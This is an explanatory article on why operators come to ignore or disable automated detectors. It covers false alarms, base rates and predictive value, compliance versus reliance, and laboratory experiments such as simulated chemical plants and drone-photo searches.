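# How false alarms and failures on easy cases lead operators to stop using an automated detector

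## What a detector's alarms tell an operator, and the ways operators stop using it

An automated detector gives a signal when its input indicates that a particular event or object is present. Examples include smoke alarms, hospital bedside monitors, cockpit collision warnings, programs that search software for bugs, and services that schools buy to flag AI-written essays. Usually the detector only gives the signal, and an operator, the person or organisation that receives it, decides what to do. Operators often rely on the signal less than the designers hoped. They respond late, look for confirmation first, ignore the alarm or turn the detector off.

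Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have two main explanations for why operators stop using a detector. The first is the cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, in which people who have sat through many false alarms respond more slowly or less often to later alarms, including true ones. The second is that easy errors, a detector's mistakes on cases the operator would have found easy, may reduce trust more than mistakes on hard cases. Experiments have found evidence for and against both explanations. Much depends on how often a detector's alarms are true, and even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

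### Four outcomes and one threshold

A yes-or-no detector has four possible outcomes. If the event is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the event is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct.

Detectors make errors because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Whoever builds the test has to choose a threshold and treat every reading above it as disease. With the threshold at 30, healthy eyes that read between 30 and 40 cause false alarms, and the test misses diseased eyes that read below 30. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches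 more diseased eyes but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold to catch more cases can greatly increase false alarms. In an invented example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who follows up every woman with at least a 5% probability of breast cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those numbers to 95 and 50. Only better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms at once, because it makes the readings for women with and without cancer overlap less.

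Wiczorek and Meyer observe in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) that designers tend to put avoiding misses first, so most detectors err towards false alarms. Buyers have encouraged this too. Swets and colleagues reported that purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate in the contract but no false alarm rate, and received systems that met those terms.

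### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 cases, 10 of which contain the event, a base rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990.

| | Event present (10 cases) | Event absent (9,990 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 hits | about 100 false alarms |
| Silence | 1 miss | about 9,890 correct silences |

The operator gets about 109 alarms, of which 9, or 8%, are true. That share is the predictive value. In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate,

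predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Raising the hit rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 10 events would have a predictive value of only 9%. But cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% leaves 10 false alarms beside the 9 hits and raises the predictive value to about 47%.

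That last figure assumes a better detector. Raising the threshold on the old one would also reduce hits. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, as textbooks usually assume, a threshold strict enough for a 0.1% false alarm rate would catch about 7 of the 10 events, with a predictive value of about 41%. The operator would have about 90 fewer false alarms and two more missed events.

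How often a detector's alarms are true depends as much on how common the event is as on how good the detector is. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, imagine an airport detector that recognises 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 holds a threat, 16% of its alarms are true. Swets and colleagues cite a 1989 estimate for a plastic explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering, which had the same two rates. It would have produced 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, conclude that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning with few false alarms per mile will mostly be wrong when it sounds. Getty, Swets and colleagues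 (1995) make the same point about danger warnings in general, including those from very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

An operator experiences a detector's predictive value but rarely its false alarm rate. To work out the false alarm rate in the example, someone would have to count the 9,890 harmless cases that raised no alarm, and operators have no reason to do so. They do notice the 109 alarms, and after attending to them they know that 100 were false. A maker can truthfully advertise a 1% false alarm rate for a detector whose alarms are wrong eleven times out of twelve. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, similarly reason that experience can teach operators roughly how often alarms and silences are right, but not the detector's technical rates. Operators can learn this only where they find out afterwards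 whether an alarm was true, and in some jobs they don't.

Du and colleagues tested whether people use a detector differently depending on which accuracy figures they are given. Their 60 participants used a joystick to steer a drifting circle while a detector searched drone photographs for a threat, in this case a person. Participants could stop steering to check the photographs themselves. One group learned how often the detector sounded an alarm when a threat was present and how often it stayed silent when there was none. Another group learned how often an alarm was correct and how often silence was correct. With the weaker of two detectors, whose silences were correct 92% of the time, the second group accepted a silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with only 38% for the first group. The first group also scored worse overall, because needless checking took time from steering.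 The groups did not differ reliably in how often they acted on an alarm without checking. Threats were present in 30% of the trials, far more often than in most real settings, so the experiment does not show how people would use these figures when threats are rare.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

A detector's silence also gives operators information, and they can treat it differently from an alarm. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as the detector suggests when it gives an alarm, and reliance means leaving the matter alone while the detector is silent. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

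In the worked example, an alarm is right 8% of the time, but a silence is right in 9,890 cases out of 9,891. A sensible operator would doubt the alarms and go on relying on the silences. Experiments are needed to show whether people do this, or whether false alarms also make them rely less on the silences. People also sometimes comply too much with alarms. The students in Meyer's 2001 experiment kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

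Both terms describe what operators do, whereas trust describes what they think and feel. Lee and See stress this difference in *Trust in automation* (2004), though they use "reliance" more broadly than Meyer, for any use of automation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Attitudes shape intentions, but intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a detector but lack the time to use it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a nurse may think little of a monitor but answer its alarms because the hospital requires it.

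In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the groups' reliance on the detector differed greatly, but how much they said they trusted it did not differ significantly. The researchers measured trust with a single sliding scale, which may have been too coarse to show a difference. Still, a survey in which operators report less trust is weak evidence that they use the detector less.

### From a late response to a cancelled contract

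Lee and See point out that use is a matter of degree, so an operator can also stop using a detector only in part. In the mildest form, the operator still answers every alarm but finishes something else first. That delay may be harmless if the alarm is for a slow leak, but it may be fatal if an aircraft is falling.

The next response is cross-checking, which means looking at other evidence before acting. Manzey and colleagues note that this is possible only in some settings. A pilot with an icing alert may have nothing else to consult and must either comply or ignore it. Operators who cross-check every alarm comply less readily, but they still use the detector to decide where to look. In the worked example, they find 9 events in 109 checks, or about 12 checks per event, compared with about 1,000 without the detector. Studies that record only the final decision can easily miss cross-checking.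 *RelEYEance* (2025), an eye-tracking study of people monitoring a system with AI-suggested alarms, found that the way people looked at the evidence distinguished appropriate use from overuse and underuse.

Operators who ignore some or all alarms have given up more of the detector's help. Matthew Wald reported in the *New York Times* in 2010 that federal investigators had concluded that a 2009 crash on the Washington subway, which killed nine people, happened partly because train dispatchers were ignoring 9,000 alarms a week.

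An operator can also silence the alarm while the detector keeps working. In January 1987 a Conrail engineer passed trackside signals in Maryland and came into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. Investigators found tape over a warning whistle in the cab, according to the Associated Press report *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987). The engineer denied putting it there. The whistle largely duplicated the signal lights in the cab, and other engineers said crews sometimes muffled it because it was annoying. Their complaint was about nuisance alarms, which are correct by the detector's rule but call for no action, as when a whistle announces a signal the engineer has already seen. Lees and Lee make a similar distinction for cars in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007). False alarms correspond to no threat and make no sense to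 the driver, while unnecessary alarms occur when the algorithm finds a hazard and the driver does not.

Operators who switch the detector off also lose the information they got from its silence. Anyone who doesn't know it is off may keep relying on it. According to Wald, a worker from the Transocean drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico told investigators in 2010 that someone had deliberately disabled an alarm for explosive gas months before. Swets and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration itself once ordered collision-warning devices on commercial airliners shut down because they seriously distracted both pilots and air traffic controllers.

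A university, police department or other organisation that buys its detector from a supplier can also end the contract. This is the hardest step to reverse, and it takes the detector away from every employee, including any who found it useful.

### When low use counts as disuse

The field takes the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Parasuraman and Riley held that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the threshold had not considered the base rate. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) gives a standard for judging underuse. It counts failing to rely on an aid as disuse only where relying on it would have brought the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Leaving a detector unused is therefore the right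 decision if the operator does better without it. Whether it is better to ignore an alarm depends on the alarm's predictive value and the consequences of each kind of error.

A detector should therefore be judged by comparing how the operator performs with it and without it, and operators do not always perform better with one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite an analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods in which the operator and detector together may outperform the operator alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

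Dzindolet and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which students learned that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. 67% still chose to ignore its decisions, which is clearly disuse. Misuse was more common than disuse in another experiment, where students saw an aid's decision before judging whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier. They followed the aid on 27% of the trials where it was wrong and overruled it on 13% of those where it was right.

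The standard is harder to apply outside the laboratory. An engineer who watches the cab lights loses nothing on an ordinary day by muffling a whistle that repeats them, but the whistle is needed on the rare day when the engineer is not watching. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the Maryland collision on the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the lack of automatic safety backup devices, and listed the muted whistle among the contributing causes.

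## Experiments on alarms that are mostly false

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a series of experiments on how false alarms affect people's fear and protective behaviour. In one set-up, three successive warnings led up to a shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Operators at work face a further difficulty because they usually have to leave another task to answer an alarm, and later experiments added such a task.

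Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, timed how quickly people answered warnings while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged accurate tracking and fast answers. According to a review by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly answered at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were true, the lowest value tested. When the share of true warnings was middling to low, response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one rather than lengthening evenly as the share fell. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so people did not lose by finishing something else before answering.

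Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied whether people answered alarms at all. They had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none. In the dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) used the same number of students and the same three levels of alarm reliability, and reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

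Probability matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of alarms is true and the operator answers that same share at random, they treat *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the alarms correctly. When 75% of alarms are true, matching gives 62.5% correct, whereas answering every alarm gives 75%. When 25% are true, matching again gives 62.5%, and ignoring every alarm gives 75%.

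### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants to test how people respond over a wider range of predictive values, and whether they respond differently when they can check an alarm. Participants played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a detector showed a green light for products it classified as sound and a red light for those it classified as faulty. The operator had five seconds to let the container pass or click a button to send it for reworking. Meanwhile, the operator had to keep ordering chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing in the result.

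The same poor detector was used throughout. It caught 80% of faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied its predictive value by changing how many containers were faulty. The numbers of alarms in the table below follow from those rates.

| Faulty containers | Alarms per 100 containers | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
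| 5% | 42 | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 47 | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 53 | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 62 | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 72 | 90% | 41% |

As the alarms became more trustworthy, they also became more frequent, and the absence of an alarm became less trustworthy. A difference between the top and bottom rows therefore does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake. They then saw a table of how often the detector was right and wrong, so they knew their detector better than most real operators know theirs. After that, they worked through two blocks of 100 containers without feedback.

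By the second block, participants answered only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true. They answered nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were true, and the response rate jumped between the 50% and 70% conditions. Most individuals in the lower conditions did not match their response rate to the percentage of true alarms, although the group averages look like such probability matching. Of the 35 people in the three conditions where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. These were seven of the 12 people in the 10% condition, five of 11 in the 30% condition and four of 12 in the 50% condition. Another 16 answered some alarms and ignored others, and three answered every alarm.

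The people with a mixed strategy did not match the probabilities exactly. On average, they answered 20% of alarms when 10% were true, and 66% when half were true. Their response rate did not differ significantly from the share of true alarms only in the 30% condition, where they answered 47%, but that figure came from just five people.

### When an alarm is worth answering

Whether those 16 people were wrong to ignore the alarms depends on what each kind of error costs. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, set out the comparison, which they credit to Meyer's 2004 paper on hazard warnings. Let *p* be the predictive value, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, both measured against making the right decision. An operator who acts on an alarm has a probability of 1 − *p* of paying *F*. An operator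 who ignores it has a probability of *p* of paying *M*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Manzey and colleagues gave participants two points for each correct decision about a container and deducted two for either kind of error. *F* and *M* were therefore equal, and the rule gives a threshold of 50%. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring every alarm earned the most points. In the 10% condition, 100 containers produced about four true alarms and 38 false ones, so ignoring all 42 alarms gained about 68 points and answering them all lost about 68. At 50% the two policies earned the same, but answering took time away from ordering chemicals, and each correct order earned 1.5 points. Participants sent more orders in the three conditions with the lowest predictive values.

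Judged by their payoffs, people in the lower conditions who chose wrongly did so by responding to too many alarms, so ignoring the alarms was not disuse. But ignoring them let every faulty container through, and Manzey and colleagues add that a choice can be rational in this sense without being safe.

The answer changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Counting each response to a false alarm as one unit of harm, ignoring every alarm in the 10% condition would do 36 units of harm through the four missed faults, and acting on every alarm would do 38, so the operator could reasonably do either. In the 30% condition, with about 14 true alarms and 33 false ones, ignoring them all would do 126 units of harm and acting on them all would do 33, so the five people who ignored nearly every alarm there would have been making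 a serious mistake. For the detector in the earlier worked example, whose alarms were true 8% of the time, answering is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

Outside the laboratory, operators seldom know exactly how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, and misses are often much worse. Manzey and colleagues therefore advise requiring operators to answer every alarm when a miss would be disastrous and checking is impossible, as airlines usually do for collision-avoidance alerts in the cockpit. They suggest automating the response altogether when more than half of the alarms are true and operators cannot check them, since people answer nearly all such alarms anyway.

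The same rule applies to green lights, which meant no alarm. In the condition where 81% of containers were faulty, 59% of those that got a green light were faulty too, so the best policy was to rework everything. Only two of the 10 people in that condition treated nearly every green light as an alarm. In the three conditions where at least 86% of green lights were correct, everyone accepted almost all of them, however many false alarms they had seen. Manzey and colleagues take this as support for Meyer's view that false alarms reduce compliance without reducing reliance. But green lights were most often correct in the conditions where alarms were most often false, which could have hidden any spread of distrust from alarms to green lights. They acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to test for such a spread.

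People also seem to find predictive values easier to work with than hit and false alarm rates. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of a detector in a simulated factory. All the students knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. One third also learned the predictive values for each setting, and another third learned the hit and false alarm rates. No group chose the best thresholds, but the students who knew the predictive values came closest.

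### What changes when operators can check

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students a button for cross-checking. It brought up a heat image of the container, and the image always showed whether the product was sound. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Cross-checking was the most common response to an alarm in every condition except the one where 90% of alarms were true. In the two conditions with the smallest share of true alarms, only two of 32 people ignored more than half of the alarms, and nobody ignored 90% of them. Participants also responded to alarms more accurately when most were false. They got 98% right when 10% of alarms were true and 95% right when 30% were, but only 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were. Accuracy was lower in the last two conditions because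 participants more often obeyed an alarm without checking it.

Because checking took time, participants completed only about 61 orders per block in the three conditions with the lowest predictive values, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that they checked too much. At the earlier pace of 75 orders in a 13-minute block, eight seconds of ordering earned a little over one point. When half the alarms were true, a check improved the expected result of a decision by two points, more than the ordering time was worth. When 10% were true, a check added only 0.4 points, because ignoring the alarm was right nine times in ten.

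Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most when they were least certain, at 50%, and to check seldom at either extreme. This prediction held only at the upper end. People accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, although both errors carried a two-point penalty. The researchers suggest that playing a plant operator may have made misses feel more serious. They also suggest that people may find it more forgivable to err by following a detector than by ignoring it.

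The third experiment, with 60 students, made checking harder by requiring them to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Adding a third task had a larger effect than slowing the checks. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. When 10% of alarms were true, they now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that condition ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, they obeyed most alarms without checking. Cross-checking remained the most common response only in the 30% and 50% conditions. The extra task also led people to check fewer green lights, which meant no alarm. In the second experiment, people checked almost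 no green lights when 98% were correct but about 40% when 93% were. In the fourth, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct.

Access to other evidence can therefore keep people from ignoring alarms, provided they have time to use it. James Bliss found a similar effect with better detectors in a review, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, of studies in which 50% to 75% of alarms were true. At most 12% of participants used an all-or-none strategy when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not. The plant was a favourable setting, however, because a check always showed whether an alarm was true, which few gauges or camera images can do, and one detector produced all the alarms. Participants also needed only a few clicks to answer an alarm, so the experiments may overstate how readily operators comply when the response is laborious.

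### How people adjust with experience

In the fable, trust wears away over repeated alarms, so the order of events matters as well as the average. In the first plant experiment, differences between the conditions grew from the first block to the second. Schuler and Yang tracked the change more closely, over 100 trials, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. Their 41 students did much the same task as in the experiment by Du and colleagues, steering a circle while a detector searched drone photographs for people. The researchers gave the students feedback on their performance after every trial but did not tell them how accurate the detector was.

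These students used the detector more as they gained experience. They acted on 29% of alarms without checking the photographs in the first 25 trials, and on 54% in the last 25. When the detector stayed silent, the share of trials in which they accepted this without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Their scores for finding people hardly changed, but their tracking improved because they spent more time on it.

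The 54% average again hid a split among the students. By the end, about 15 of the 41 obeyed nearly every alarm without checking, up from four at the start, and about as many obeyed almost none without checking. Those in the second group may still have been looking at the photographs, so they were not necessarily ignoring the detector. The experiment shows that false alarms need not reduce compliance if enough alarms are true, but since 70% were true here, it does not show how people adapt when most are false.

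People do not always learn to treat good and bad warnings differently. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants kept responding to uninformative warnings to the end, and found those built into the display they were judging hardest to ignore. In one of the road hazard experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants instead ignored the warning sounds, whether reliable or not. That paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. Predictive value strongly influenced behaviour in the chemical plant experiment, where participants had practised with the detector and seen its exact record. It may matter less to people who have neither practised with a detector nor seen its record.

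### Alarms that state their likelihood

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether a reading is just above the threshold or far above it, so operators cannot tell from the alarm how strong the evidence is. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has more than one threshold, so strong evidence triggers an alarm and weaker evidence triggers a milder warning. Manzey and colleagues recommend graded alarms for operators who cannot check whether an alarm is true, and report earlier research in which such operators made significantly better decisions with them.

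The settings for a simulated baggage detector in Zhou's (2026) *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* show how grading alarms can help. At the lowest of three accuracy levels, where 70% of the detector's judgements were correct, 100 bags produced 42 "Danger" messages, of which 21 were true. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an operator with no other evidence does equally well by obeying or ignoring all the messages, making 21 errors either way. The graded version divided the same 42 bags into 13 marked "Danger", of which nine were true, and 29 marked "Warning", of which 12 were true. Obeying "Danger" and ignoring "Warning" would produce 16 errors: four false alarms and 12 misses. The operator would still ignore many alarms, but they would be the ones least likely to be true.

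Zhou's participants had other evidence because they saw every X-ray image, and they made the final decision themselves. Grading the alarms did not reliably help them. When the detector was right 70% or 80% of the time, Zhou found that people told dangerous bags from safe ones about equally well with graded and ordinary alarms, with no significant difference between the two. When it was right 90% of the time, they did worse with graded alarms than with ordinary ones, and worse than the detector would have done alone. At that accuracy, only seven bags in 100 received a "Warning", so grading added little information. The experiment had only 18 participants, six at each level of accuracy, which is too few to establish that graded alarms do harm. Wickens and Colcombe, who studied alerts for a cockpit traffic display, likewise concluded that the possible benefits of likelihood alarms needed more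 research.

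## An experiment comparing false alarms with missed events

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a detector's alarms, from reliance, which is trusting its silence. If the two are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. False alarms should make operators slower or less willing to act on an alarm, because alarms become less trustworthy, but they give no reason to doubt the detector's silence. An operator who knows that the detector misses events has to keep watching for them, at the expense of other work, but can still act at once when an alarm sounds.

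The chemical plant experiments left this open, but researchers at the University of Illinois had earlier found hints that the prediction was wrong. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights. An aid that gave many false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges it monitored and away from their other tasks. But the early studies typically included only two or three errors of the type being studied, too few for firm conclusions.

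### 32 false alarms or 32 misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment that included many more errors and tested false alarms and misses separately. Its 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge lower on the screen. Two numbers above the gauge gave a safe value and a permitted margin, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and both changed every 30 seconds. The students had to press a key when the reading left the safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

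One group of students had no aid. The other three groups heard a synthetic voice whenever an automated aid classified the reading as out of range. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and one missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's own answer was correct.

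| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Students' sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, true alarms only | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
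| Agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, regardless of whether they lean towards answering yes or no. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where both rates are calculated from the person's answers and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A sensitivity of zero means the person does no better than guessing.

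Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Those whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. However, each group had only seven or eight people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect moderate harm from misses.

The false alarms slowed people down because people were checking the alarms against the gauge. They agreed with 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones, and they could not have told the two apart without looking at the gauge. They took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as students with the perfect aid did. The gauge was easy to misread, so unlike a check in the chemical plant, looking at it did not always show whether an alarm was true.

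The agreement rates and the numbers of trials imply that students with the false-alarm aid reported about 93% of failures, but also reported a failure in about 30% of normal trials. The figures were about 96% and 18% for the group whose aid missed failures, and about 96% and 7% for the group with the perfect aid. The false-alarm group therefore lost accuracy mostly by believing false alarms, and only a little by rejecting true ones. These students would have done better with the aid switched off, so switching it off would not have counted as disuse.

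### Whether false alarms reduced reliance

As predicted, students whose aid missed failures answered its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid, but they also watched the gauge closely. They caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

To see whether false alarms had affected reliance, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students using it had no need to look at the gauge during this time. Yet their mean tracking error was 243, significantly higher than with the perfect aid. The mean for students whose aid missed failures was 182, which was not significantly different from that of the false-alarm group. The report gives means of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but these figures are probably swapped, because the text says the perfect aid may have improved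 tracking, and a lower error is better. Both means are well below those for the imperfect aids.

The researchers concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. The first part of that conclusion depends on the tracking scores. When the false-alarm aid stayed silent for a whole trial, students accepted this 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the perfect aid. Each student had only eight such trials.

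Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The main one is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks a false alarm sees the error immediately, but may discover a miss only at the end of the trial or not at all. False alarms are also annoying. Operators may therefore come to see the aid as error-prone in general, both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't.

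The sounds themselves may also have been distracting. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the aid that missed failures. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. The researchers doubt this because the students answered slowly, but slow answers show only that looking ahead did not save enough time to make up for the checking. Looking ahead would have made sense even for someone who fully trusted the silences, because an alarm was very likely to sound within 12 seconds and was true only 56% of the time.

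The experiment also cannot show whether compliance and reliance come from separate kinds of trust. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that a single process might explain the results. False alarms might reduce general trust in the automation more than misses do, enough to affect both compliance and reliance.

### Later tests of independence

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that made either false alarms or misses. False alarms reduced compliance considerably and reliance somewhat, while misses reduced reliance considerably and compliance somewhat. This contradicts the finding that misses leave compliance unchanged, and it does not support the view that compliance and reliance are completely independent. Rice and Hunt concluded from a related experiment, reported in *Providing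 Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), that only a theory with more than one process could account for people's behaviour.

A later experiment tested the explanation that false alarms are easier to notice. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was present, or a green cue, meaning it was absent. After each answer they learned whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible. In two groups, 90% of green cues were correct, but 75% of red cues were correct in one group and 95% in the other. Students should have relied on the green cues equally in both groups, but they did so only when 95% of the red cues were correct. Varying the accuracy of the green cues between the other two groups had no significant effect on compliance with the red cues.

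This is the same asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, but two of their explanations do not fit it. One cue appeared on every trial, so false alarms did not add interruptions, and participants had no second task during which they could glance ahead. The greater visibility of false alarms can explain the asymmetry only if people pay more attention to alarms even when both errors are equally easy to see. Another explanation is that people fear failing to act more than acting needlessly, so they stop relying on silence as soon as anything makes them doubt the detector. But each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the green cues on compliance.

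Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports evidence that people's responses to alarms and to silences are independent. In the experiment, 125 students did the same drone-photograph task as in the study by Schuler and Yang. In the group with the least accurate alarms, only 18% of which were true, students ignored 8% of alarms without checking in the first quarter of the experiment and 36% in the last. Silences were correct 96% of the time in this group, and the share that students accepted without checking rose from 47% to 66% over the same period.

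That pattern is hard to explain if people have only a single, general trust in the detector, which false alarms reduce. But reliance rose in every group as students gained practice, and the groups with the least reliable alarms again had the most reliable silences. A comparison group with equally reliable silences and fewer false alarms might have relied on the silences even more.

The effects on trust are less clear than those on behaviour. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) found that trust accounted for the link between false alarms and lower compliance, but their evidence suggested that it did not account for the link between misses and reliance. One reading is that when a detector misses events, people watch it out of ordinary caution, however much they trust it.

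In another experiment, 50 students searched sonar images for underwater mines with advice from an automated aid and a supposed human teammate. The aid was wrong in about 31% of trials for both groups, but most of its errors were false alarms for one group and misses for the other. Trust in the aid declined in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had also found that the two kinds of error had similar effects. The students received no feedback during the main task, and sonar images are hard to read, so they may often have mistaken false alarms for real mines. If so, the result fits the idea that false alarms are especially harmful only when operators can recognise them. The published results cover questionnaire answers about trust and self-confidence, not whether the students followed the aid.

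### Comparing errors one for one

Whether false alarms are worse than misses depends on how the two are compared. Dixon and colleagues compared equal numbers of errors. Schuler instead compared how much people's behaviour changes when alarms or silences become less trustworthy by the same amount, pooling results from 22 studies in which people had a second task. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and for every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The difference was not significant.

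Schuler describes an experiment in which Gérard and Manzey (2010) used a simulated chemical plant. It suggests that people are more sensitive to misses on this measure. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%, so a few misses were enough to make people go back to checking.

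Designers, however, usually have to decide whether to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe tested this tradeoff with student pilots, who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. In the first experiment, the ordinary two-state alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 cases. In the second, with different pilots and a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

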